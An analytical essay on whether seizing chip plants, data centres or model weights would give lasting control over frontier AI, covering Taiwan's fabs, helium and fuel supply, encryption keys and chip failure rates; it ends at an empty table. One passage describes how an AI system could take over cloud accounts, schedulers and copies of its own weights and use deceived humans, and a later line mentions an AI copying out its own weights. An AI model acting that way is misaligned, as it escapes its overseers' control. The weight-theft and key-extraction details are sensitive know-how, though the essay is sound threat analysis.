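# Chips, Data Centres and Power Grids: Does Seizing AI Infrastructure Give Lasting Control?

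## What would be seized, and what would count as lasting control?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, depends on a great deal of physical equipment. Companies train and run these models on AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors built for the calculations that AI models need. Data centres house these chips by the tens of thousands, and the largest centres draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The computing power the chips supply is usually called compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP.

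A few firms and a few places account for most of this equipment, so someone might be able to seize it and thereby take control of AI. Seizure means taking possession or command of infrastructure by force, law or intrusion, without the owner's free consent. Examples include an army occupying a chip plant, a government nationalising a cloud company against its will, and a hacker locking the administrators out of a cluster. How much control any of them would still have a year later depends on what the equipment needs to keep working.

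### From a design file to a running machine

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design the layout of an AI chip's circuits, which takes a year or longer according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They send the finished files to a fab, a plant that builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers about 30 centimetres across. The fab prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, a process called EUV lithography, on machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

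Other plants meanwhile produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit, and only at that point does the AI chip exist as a product. Assemblers mount the chips in servers, together with ordinary processors and network hardware. A data centre links thousands of these servers, carries off their heat and distributes current to them. The current itself comes from the grid or from generators on the site, and the site needs a lot of it: roughly twice the rated draw of the chips alone, by Epoch AI's reckoning. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, and most of the public figures on compute come from it.)

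The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chip fabrication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan. Many more firms can build data centres, but not quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes about twenty-four months from approval to the first running chips in the United States, and forty-two in Germany. OpenAI completed the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months.

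Captured chips are worth little to someone with nowhere to run them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by a network engineer, reports that air cooling alone is not enough once a rack of servers draws more than 20 to 30 kilowatts, as racks now commonly do. The new holder would need a building with liquid cooling and a big enough power connection.

### Models, weights and the two kinds of work

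The chips are used to train models and to run them. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the chips run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Later stages of training reward the model for good answers or for finishing tasks. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, puts a user's request through the same arithmetic with the weights fixed. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training and many experiments.

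Training ties thousands of chips together so tightly that a delay in one place holds up the rest, so Cruzes rates it as very hard to move or split up. Running a model is easier to spread out because an operator can put a copy at each of several sites. Anyone seizing chips to make new models would therefore probably gain more from one large site than from the same number of chips in ten small ones.

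Weights differ from everything else in the chain because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but only with suitable chips.

### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

The number of chips each owner has is a poor measure of its computing power, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses manufacturers' specifications, and actual performance varies with the job.

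Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that on this measure five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. The five American companies are the largest of the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres.

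The Chinese figure understates what China can use because it omits chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Buyers worldwide had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so adding the median estimate would raise China's share to eight or nine per cent.

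No later breakdown by company has appeared, but there is a newer one by country. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had ended up since 2022. It put 72 per cent of their computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. It reached 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to the same report, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly double its share of computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

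Ownership is a poor guide to use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they work on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
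|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI, since absorbed by SpaceX |

These figures will all be much higher by now, as OpenAI alone planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, but the proportions are still useful. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the compute then in operation, and the five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest selects posts and adverts for social media users or serves smaller developers. AI chips seized at random would therefore probably not be in use for frontier AI.

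A rented data centre can also belong to the tenant's competitor. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A court order against xAI would seize different things at that site than a break-in to Anthropic's accounts would.

### Four things "control" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether seizing compute would work comes from confusing four things: possessing equipment, operating it, denying it to others, and renewing it.

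Possession means having the equipment, through legal ownership or physical control. Operation means getting it to do the work one wants, which requires power, cooling, passwords, software and people who know the site. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe a system, decide what it should do and make it do so). Cruzes is writing about regions and network operators rather than occupiers, but an occupier could easily end up with legal sovereignty and no operational sovereignty. Companies commonly operate equipment they don't possess, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with vast fleets of machines. Their control is incomplete, however, because cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, where the developer may be unable to switch the machines to research,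 as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes.

Denial means stopping a rival from having or using something, whether or not one can use it oneself. This is much easier than seizing something and putting it to use. During the 2026 war in the Gulf, Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which it could do without being able to run the site. But denial only reduces what others have. It may give an advantage to a state with plenty of compute elsewhere, but it doesn't provide any to a state that has none.

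Renewal means replacing equipment that wears out or becomes outdated, and adding more. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, while the rest of the world keeps buying. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* figures. Unlike possession and operation, which concern one site at a time, renewal depends on every stage of the supply chain, back to chip design.

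Lasting control is the ability to keep running, repairing, renewing and expanding frontier AI for years against opposition. Nobody meets this standard alone today. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and designs many of its own chips, yet its fleet would almost stop growing if TSMC stopped delivering. Google's suppliers keep delivering because they want its money. A seizure puts those deliveries at risk, so the new holder can end up with less control than the old owner had, even if every machine survives intact.

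One objection is that this standard is too strict. Perhaps a holder would need the machines for only a few months, if in that time it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals together. It could then compel the suppliers, so renewal would follow from victory instead of being a condition for it. This objection is serious, and its strength depends on how much a fixed stock of chips can accomplish in a short time. But the holder would still need renewal eventually, and it would be exposed if gaining the advantage took years instead of months.

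### Who might do the seizing

A foreign state can seize by force what its army can reach. For China, that mainly means Taiwan, whose chip fabrication and packaging plants are the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. Most of the world's installed compute is in the United States, which no foreign army is likely to invade, so a foreign state would have to break in over the network, steal model weights, or settle for denying others the use of that compute. Data centres in Europe or the Gulf may be easier to seize, but they hold less compute. The whole European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

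A home government hardly needs force to seize AI infrastructure. It has legal authority over the companies on its territory, their staff and their buildings, and usually over the grid. If it acts lawfully, many of the people who run the machines may stay in their jobs. How much of the supply chain it can seize depends on the country. The United States has Nvidia, the big hyperscalers and most of the data centres, Taiwan has TSMC's main plants, and the Netherlands has ASML. No government has the whole chain, so even after a lawful and orderly takeover by its government, the United States would still have to buy from abroad.

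A faction is a group acting without the authority of the state or company it belongs to, such as officers in a coup or a handful of executives and engineers who shut their colleagues out. It can reach the sites where it has people and the accounts its members already hold. Engineers who turn on their employer already know how to operate the equipment, which a foreign army would not. They have much less control over suppliers, since TSMC could stop filling the company's orders and the local utility could stop supplying power. If the faction also captured the government and officials obeyed it, it would have the same reach at home as a home government.

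An AI system would start inside the chain, because it already runs on the chips. It might take over whatever is controlled by software, including cloud accounts, the programs that allot chips to tasks, copies of its own weights and possibly the cooling. It would then be operating the infrastructure without physically possessing it, and people in the building could still cut the power. It would also need human help, willing or deceived, to install a replacement server or repair a transformer. The exception would be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that can maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

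## Can a captured chip plant keep producing?

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are the most valuable link in the AI supply chain that an army could plausibly capture. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Suppose China seized the island and captured the fabs with every machine intact. Assuming no damage favours the invader, but it makes it easier to see what a fab needs besides machines.

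### What a fab uses up

An advanced fab takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. Over hundreds of steps, machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern into the surface, lay down a new film, polish it and repeat the cycle. If one step runs out of materials, wafers pile up behind it. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium for now* warns that a single missing input could stop a production line.

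The EUV machines need the most maintenance. Inside each one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the hot tin gives off the ultraviolet light that prints the pattern. Tin also spatters the mirror that collects the light, and other parts wear out with use. Unnamed people quoted in the Taipei Times (2024) said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but didn't say how quickly. ASML says its own employees have to service the machines, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. But some customers do part of the routine work themselves under joint service contracts, which give companies such as TSMC access to their machines' systems.

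An occupier who kept TSMC's technicians could probably run many of the machines for some weeks or months, stripping some for parts to keep others going, but output would fall the whole time. Much the same applies to less famous equipment that a fab needs to make advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points to three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit microscopically thin films and detect tiny defects.

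Photoresists and speciality chemicals come from a handful of largely Japanese suppliers, according to *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. The most delicate of these chemicals is photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer and lets the printed pattern survive etching. It deteriorates within months, so a fab can't stockpile several years' worth. TSMC keeps more than two months' stock of helium and other materials, according to a Taiwanese press report cited by TrendForce, a market research firm. If deliveries stopped on the first day of an occupation, a lack of chemicals would probably halt the fab within a few months, even if the EUV machines kept working.

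The captured fab could keep printing current designs because it would still have its photomasks, the plates that carry the patterns of chips already in production. To create new designs, the occupier would need design software, which Collins and Erickson describe as British or American, and engineers who can use it. China has many chip designers, so losing Nvidia's next design would hurt but would not stop production.

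### Helium and fuel during the Iran war

The 2026 war in the Gulf disrupted two of Taiwan's imports without anyone attacking the island. One was helium, which fabs use for cooling and finding leaks, and which has no affordable substitute. Qatar produces about 30 per cent of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas. Iranian attacks halted production at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex early in the war, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up shipments.

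Taiwan relied heavily on Qatar for helium. Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, a memo for the French institute Ifri, calculates from customs data that Qatar supplied 86 per cent of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare gas imports as a whole at nearly 88 per cent, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. TrendForce repeated a press figure of about 30 per cent, but customs data are better evidence. South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, bought about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar, according to TVBS News.

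Yet the chip plants kept running. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks. In November about 30 per cent of the world's helium was still cut off, but a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

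Money and storage explain most of why the helium supply shock didn't hit chipmakers. A Moody's analyst estimates that storage caverns hold more helium than the industry uses in a year (Petroni and Orru, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). Chipmakers' high margins also let them outbid almost every other buyer when prices doubled. TSMC had expanded its recycling after an earlier shortage, and Simorre gives recovery rates of up to 80 or 90 per cent. Buyers also switched suppliers. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from anywhere else (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

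An occupied fab would keep its recycling equipment but might lose its American and European helium suppliers. China couldn't easily replace them with domestic production. *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026) reports that China still imports much of its helium, and in July the country temporarily banned exports to protect its domestic supply. But a fab that recovers 80 to 90 per cent of its helium has to buy only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, which Russia could plausibly supply. A helium embargo would therefore put little pressure on China.

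Cutting off neon looks even less likely to stop a captured plant. Neon is used in the lasers of older lithography machines, which print many of the layers even on advanced chips. Two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon shut down when Russia invaded in 2022. Chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and buying from other suppliers, some of them in China.

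Fuel is a more serious problem. Liquefied natural gas generates 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, and Qatar supplied a third of the gas in 2025. When those shipments stopped, Taiwan's state gas importer bought replacements at crisis prices and received cargoes originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre estimates its extra costs for gas and oil at about $6.5 billion by the middle of the year. The government also held down electricity prices, and in September it was seeking another NT$71.1 billion (about $2.2 billion) in public money before deciding on new rates (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*).

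Taiwan got through because ships could still reach it and because its neighbours, as Simorre notes, wanted its chip production to continue. A Chinese blockade would stop the ships whatever the neighbours wanted. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Taiwan's reserves in spring 2026 at 12 days of liquefied gas and 40 days of coal. Taiwan News reports that in CSIS's 26 war games of a blockade, gas usually ran out within ten days, and coal and oil within seven to twenty weeks. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that electricity output might fall to a fifth of its normal level, at which point all manufacturing would cease. TSMC alone normally uses 9 per cent of the island's electricity, so keeping it at full production would take nearly half of what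 was left.

A victorious China would presumably end the blockade and send fuel. During the Hormuz crisis, Beijing promoted unification as a solution to Taiwan's shortages of electricity, gas and oil. So a fuel shortage would threaten the fabs mainly during the fighting, when a long power cut could ruin the machines before anyone captured them.

It is uncertain how badly idle machines deteriorate. Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist, argues in The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* that they gather dust and need extensive cleaning after even a few days offline, and refurbishing or rebuilding after weeks. Turton relies partly on unnamed experts, and Samsung's experience was less bleak. Its plant in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and was back to nearly normal output about six weeks later. But Samsung had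 its full staff and its suppliers' help, and the plant made older kinds of chip without EUV machines. An occupier would have to restart more delicate equipment with less help.

### The engineers

Much of the knowledge that makes a chip plant productive is not written down. Engineers learn from experience which readings to worry about, how supposedly identical machines differ, and what to adjust when a batch comes out slightly wrong. Their skill affects yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

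A simple calculation shows why small lapses matter so much. Imagine 500 steps, each of which independently spoils one chip in ten thousand. The proportion of good chips at the end is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 95 per cent. If each step spoils one chip in a thousand, the yield drops to 61 per cent. At one in two hundred it is 8 per cent, and the fab is turning out mostly scrap, although each step still works 99.5 per cent of the time. (Real faults cluster in particular steps, so this only illustrates how losses compound.)

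An occupier would therefore need engineers to work willingly as well as follow orders. Collins and Erickson argue that forcing people to do a job well is much harder than deterring them from acting, and that even some "quiet quitting" could devastate TSMC's output. They also say that many of Taiwan's executives are American citizens or have children who are, and would hesitate to work for a company under Beijing's control. Turton expects some skilled workers to flee or end up in the army.

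Fewer engineers may refuse to work for an occupier than some expect. Most of TSMC's engineers have homes and families in Taiwan, and many could not leave during a war. Some would probably work for whoever ran the plant, from fear or for the salary, and Chinese chipmakers have recruited Taiwanese engineers for years. Yadav and Reason, in a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that an evacuation of key staff would succeed, since the organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance. The occupier would also have trouble identifying them, and could keep nine engineers out of ten and still lack the few who know how to bring the yield back up.

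### Could ASML switch the machines off?

The Taipei Times report also contains a more dramatic claim, that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades. ASML could supposedly shut them off remotely through its regular servicing and updates. It reportedly reassured Dutch officials about this when they met to discuss the threat.

The evidence that TSMC's ASML machines can be shut down remotely is thin. The claim comes from a single Bloomberg story from May 2024, as insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* shows, so later articles that repeat it add no confirmation. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. It is unclear from the story whether the shut-off would work once a fab had lost its outside connections, or whether a skilled engineer could reverse it.

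The claim is still plausible, because manufacturers of complex industrial equipment commonly monitor it remotely and several sources described the talks between governments and companies. But a remote shut-off would matter less than the headlines suggested. If the machines soon fail without spare parts anyway, it only makes production stop earlier. It would matter most if the occupier had found another source of parts or needed only a few months of production.

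### Memory and packaging

Even a fully working captured fab would make only processors. An Nvidia B200, a common AI chip, also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and practically all such memory comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. SK Hynix alone had more than half of the market in 2025. Micron has plants in Taiwan, including one in Taichung that opened in 2023, so an invader would capture some memory production. But most of the supply would remain out of reach in South Korea, and China's production of this memory is at an early stage. The occupier could use ordinary memory instead, but the processor would then spend much of its time waiting for data.

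An invader that held all of Taiwan would have an advantage in packaging because it would also hold the island's packaging plants, although these too depend on imported materials and equipment. Anyone who took over a fab elsewhere may still need those plants. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but its chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American government could take over the Arizona fab lawfully, with its staff and suppliers in place, and still have no finished AI chips until packaging plants outside Taiwan were ready.

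### The dispute over what China would gain

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because the fabs need a real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals to engineering software. Liu had an obvious motive for telling Beijing that an invasion would gain it nothing, but Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, has no such stake and broadly agrees. In *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023), Miller calls it "extraordinarily difficult", rather than impossible, to keep the plants operational without imported goods and maintenance.

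*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), a paper in a US Army War College journal, proposes that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities to deter an invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this unnecessary because Washington could forbid American companies to support the captured plants, which would then be unable to maintain their equipment. This argument depends only on the suppliers obeying the ban, so it would hold even if every engineer in Taiwan willingly worked for the occupier.

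Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could keep up sanctions, given the damage to their own economies. Most of the world's advanced chips would have vanished from the market, and China could offer to sell them again in exchange for parts and chemicals. That offer would tempt the countries whose companies make the parts, but it would give China chips only for as long as those countries agreed to the bargain.

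Jared McKinney, one of the two proponents of the destruction threat, later made a different argument, which Turton quotes from an article in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. McKinney argued that China could study the captured EUV machines and develop its own chipmaking capacity. After "short-term disruptions" it might become "a semiconductor superpower that is essentially self-reliant". His argument would hold even if foreign suppliers refused to cooperate and the captured fabs produced nothing, but it depends on Chinese engineers learning from a finished machine how to make its parts. That is difficult, because ASML itself buys the hardest components from specialists such as the German optics company Zeiss, and having one of their nearly flawless mirrors doesn't show engineers how to polish another.

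Still, captured machines would probably save China some false starts, since it is already trying to build its own. In June 2026, American officials raised concerns that EUV technology had reached China, although ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine there or any component made specially for one. McKinney and the Council's article can both be right, because they describe different periods. A cut-off could stop production within months, but engineers could still study the machines for years. Sanctions don't protect the knowledge they would gain, which may be the main prize. But it would come too late for anyone who needed new AI chips to exploit a short-lived lead, and companies elsewhere would have advanced in the meantime.

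Collins and Erickson describe a third possibility, in which China never invades. In their scenario, set in 2027, Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for months while Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Fuel and food run low, and TSMC's value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Two Chinese organisations then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the deal closes.

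A Chinese takeover of TSMC without an invasion would avoid most of the difficulties of a military seizure. The fabs would keep their power, the machines would keep running, and suppliers would not have to take sides in a war. ASML, Shin-Etsu and the British chip designer Arm have so far followed American restrictions on China, presumably because angering Washington would hurt them more than losing Chinese customers. Collins and Erickson think this might change if the United States let the takeover happen, and that American allies might refuse to cut off supplies to a Chinese-owned TSMC on which their own industries depended. The engineers would remain the weak point, because they could still resign or work badly even if nobody had shelled their homes.

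The two writers consider the scenario unlikely, and Taiwan could make it less likely by giving its government a "golden share" with the power to veto any takeover. American authorities could also try to invalidate a coerced sale of shares. But the scenario still undermines the claim that nobody can control TSMC by force, because China could use coercion to gain control of a working company, and decide who receives its chips, without capturing the plants. China would still need ASML's consent for every new EUV machine, so its control would last only while suppliers preferred selling to it over confronting it.

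### How long a replacement would take

If the fabs stopped, the rest of the world would have to build new ones, and TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests how long that would take and how much it would cost. The company announced its first fab there in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion for the site, and began construction the following year. It ran short of workers who could install the equipment and had to send technicians from Taiwan. Volume production started at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. By March 2025, TSMC's plans for the site had grown to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, at a total cost of $165 billion.

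In Hunter's 2023 article, the analyst Paul Triolo expected Arizona to provide a small, single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity. TSMC has since expanded its plans and said that about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona, but most of the Arizona fabs will take years to finish.

Replacing the Taiwanese fabs after an invasion could go faster than this, because governments would treat it as an emergency and Samsung and Intel already run EUV fabs outside Taiwan. It could also go slower, because every builder would want ASML's machines at the same time, and experienced technicians like those TSMC sent to Arizona might be stuck in Taiwan behind a blockade. Four years is a reasonable guess for the first large new fabs, and replacing all the lost capacity would take longer.

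China could therefore gain from seizing the fabs even without running them. American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese buyers, at least officially, so if production halted, the United States would lose far more new compute than China would. The United States would still have most of the chips already installed around the world, and for the first year or two that might matter more than the missing deliveries.

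## What does the occupier of a data centre obtain?

A data centre needs much less from outside than a fab does. It uses up no wafers or photoresist, and a working AI chip needs only power, cooling and instructions to keep running for years. An occupier that captured a site with 100,000 H100s intact, about a third of the computing power of Colossus 1, would have the computers but might not have the AI model that was running on them the day before.

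### The building, the credentials and the staff

An AI data centre contains chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, all of which Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts as high-value assets. Seizing one of these does not give the occupier the others. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, divides security into six layers: physical access, hardware, the network, models and data, software, and the geopolitical setting. Soldiers who enter the site have therefore got through only the physical layer.

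Running jobs on the servers requires the right credentials, meaning passwords, cryptographic keys and digital certificates, which may be kept outside the building. Soldiers who occupy the building without these credentials can only unplug the servers, while a remote administrator who has them can still start and stop jobs.

The engineers who run the cluster's software and the researchers who understand the models also mostly work elsewhere. Technicians on the site replace parts and look after the cooling, but there aren't many of them, and Brookings lists limited job creation among the reasons some communities oppose data centres. An occupier who detained everyone in the building might therefore have nobody who could start a training run.

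A home government would do much better, because it can order the company to hand over its credentials. A state that hosts a foreign company's data centre falls somewhere in between. Brookings points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. But if the UAE, for example, seized an American company's site, it would have little power over the people in California with the passwords, even though it could pressure the local technicians.

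A faction of insiders would already have some of the credentials. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which insiders cause breaches five times as often as outsiders. It adds that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to American AI data centres.

### What an absent owner can still do

Operators commonly encrypt the data on their drives, so a server needs a secret key to read it. They can keep the keys in a separate system at another site, which releases them only to machines it recognises. If the owner withdraws the keys after a seizure, the occupier has drives it cannot read. Deleting every copy of a key has the same effect as wiping the drives, and takes seconds however much data there is.

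Encryption is weakest while a model is running, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Some newer chips shield the weights even then, and can prove to a remote key system that they are running approved software. But in 2025 academic researchers showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract the secret keys behind this proof. A state with good laboratories might therefore recover weights from a captured site, particularly if it had prepared and the owner reacted slowly.

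Owners already run these sites remotely, so they can also respond to a seizure remotely. Lee describes management software that tracks which racks have spare capacity and how much power each server needs, and operators have similar tools for the computing itself. An absent owner could use these tools to stop every job, cancel accounts, copy data to another site and erase whatever was left. The occupier could prevent this by cutting the site's network cables, but that would also disconnect the servers from the system that holds their encryption keys. Any server that later restarted might then be unable to read its own drives.

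All this assumes that the owner notices the seizure and is willing to act. An armed assault is hard to miss, but a quiet intrusion may go unnoticed for weeks. The owner might also hesitate to erase a site that holds its customers' data, especially if it expected to get the building back. If the occupier were the owner's own government acting lawfully, erasing the site could be a crime.

An owner that lost one site would rarely lose its model, because developers keep copies of their weights elsewhere. At best, the occupier would obtain a copy of the weights while the owner continued to use its own. The owner would lose computing power and perhaps the latest progress of a training run.

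### What bare chips are good for

Even if the owner locked or erased everything, the occupier could try to wipe the servers and install its own software. This would be easiest with Nvidia's chips, because engineers worldwide know how to use them. Google's chips would be harder, because far fewer people outside Google and its largest customers have run them. An occupier who expected to lose the site could carry some of the hardware away. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger WSE-3 processor is much harder to steal.

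The quickest use for the chips would be to run a model whose developer has published the weights. By a rough calculation, a site with 100,000 H100s could run two million AI agents at once. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If it runs at a tenth of that speed while generating text, it produces about 1,000 tokens per second, enough for 20 agents working at 50 tokens per second each.

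The occupier would gain two million AI workers. They would be a great asset but would give it no exclusive ability, because anyone else with chips can download the same model. The big American companies would still have far more chips.

The occupier could in principle obtain a model no one else has by training a new one. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. The captured site could supply that many in 13 days if it ran as efficiently as Meta's cluster. Today's frontier models take far more, and the occupier would also need training data, working code and researchers who had trained such models before. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat a skilled workforce as something a country can build only slowly and at high cost. China already has such people, so captured chips would be worth more to it than to a militia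 or a small state.

### Taking the weights and leaving the building

Conversely, a thief could copy the weights without entering the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a hand-sized drive. Sending that much data out through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about nine days. Slowing such transfers is one reason for developers to restrict outgoing traffic from the systems that hold weights, as Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do.

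The thief needs very little hardware to run one copy of the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the trillion weights, and in practice two ordinary servers with eight chips each would do. On the assumptions above, those 16 chips would support about 320 agents. That might be enough to study the model, look for weaknesses in it or use it for hacking. A million agents would take 50,000 H100s, which is more than almost any criminal group could hide but a small share of what a large country has. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

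China could therefore use stolen weights on a large scale without capturing a data centre. For a foreign state with its own compute, stealing the weights looks like a much better way to obtain a frontier model than seizing the building. But the owner keeps every chip and can train a better model, while the thief has only one version and may not have the methods that produced it. Some of the software may suit only the owner's hardware, so a model built for Google's chips would need adapting before it ran well on Nvidia's or Huawei's.

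A thief without compute would have to rent it, and the cloud company could then close the account. An AI system that copied its own weights out of a data centre would face the same problem.

### How many chips would still work?

The occupier of a data centre has to keep its chips working. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35. Meta still used the cluster productively more than 90 per cent of the time, because software restarted the job from its last saved state and only three incidents needed much manual work.

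Later studies suggest that such interruptions are normal. Kokolis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed eleven months of records from two Meta clusters with older A100 chips. Jobs using 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, and the researchers projected 1.8 hours for jobs using 16,384. A few bad servers caused a disproportionate share of the failures, and removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 to 4 per cent. An occupier could do the same only with people who knew how to find those servers. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, found that H100s on an American research system had memory errors about three times as often as A100s, although their other critical hardware was more reliable.

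Most of these interruptions don't mean a chip is dead, since many faults disappear after a restart. Operators publish little about permanent failures, so any estimate of how a captured fleet would shrink is rough. A pessimistic estimate treats all 220 of Meta's chip and memory faults as permanent, which gives a loss of 1.3 per cent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. A more hopeful guess is 3 per cent a year. If a fixed share *r* of the surviving chips fails each year and the occupier has no spares, a fleet of 100,000 chips falls to 100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t* after *t* years.

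| Assumption | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
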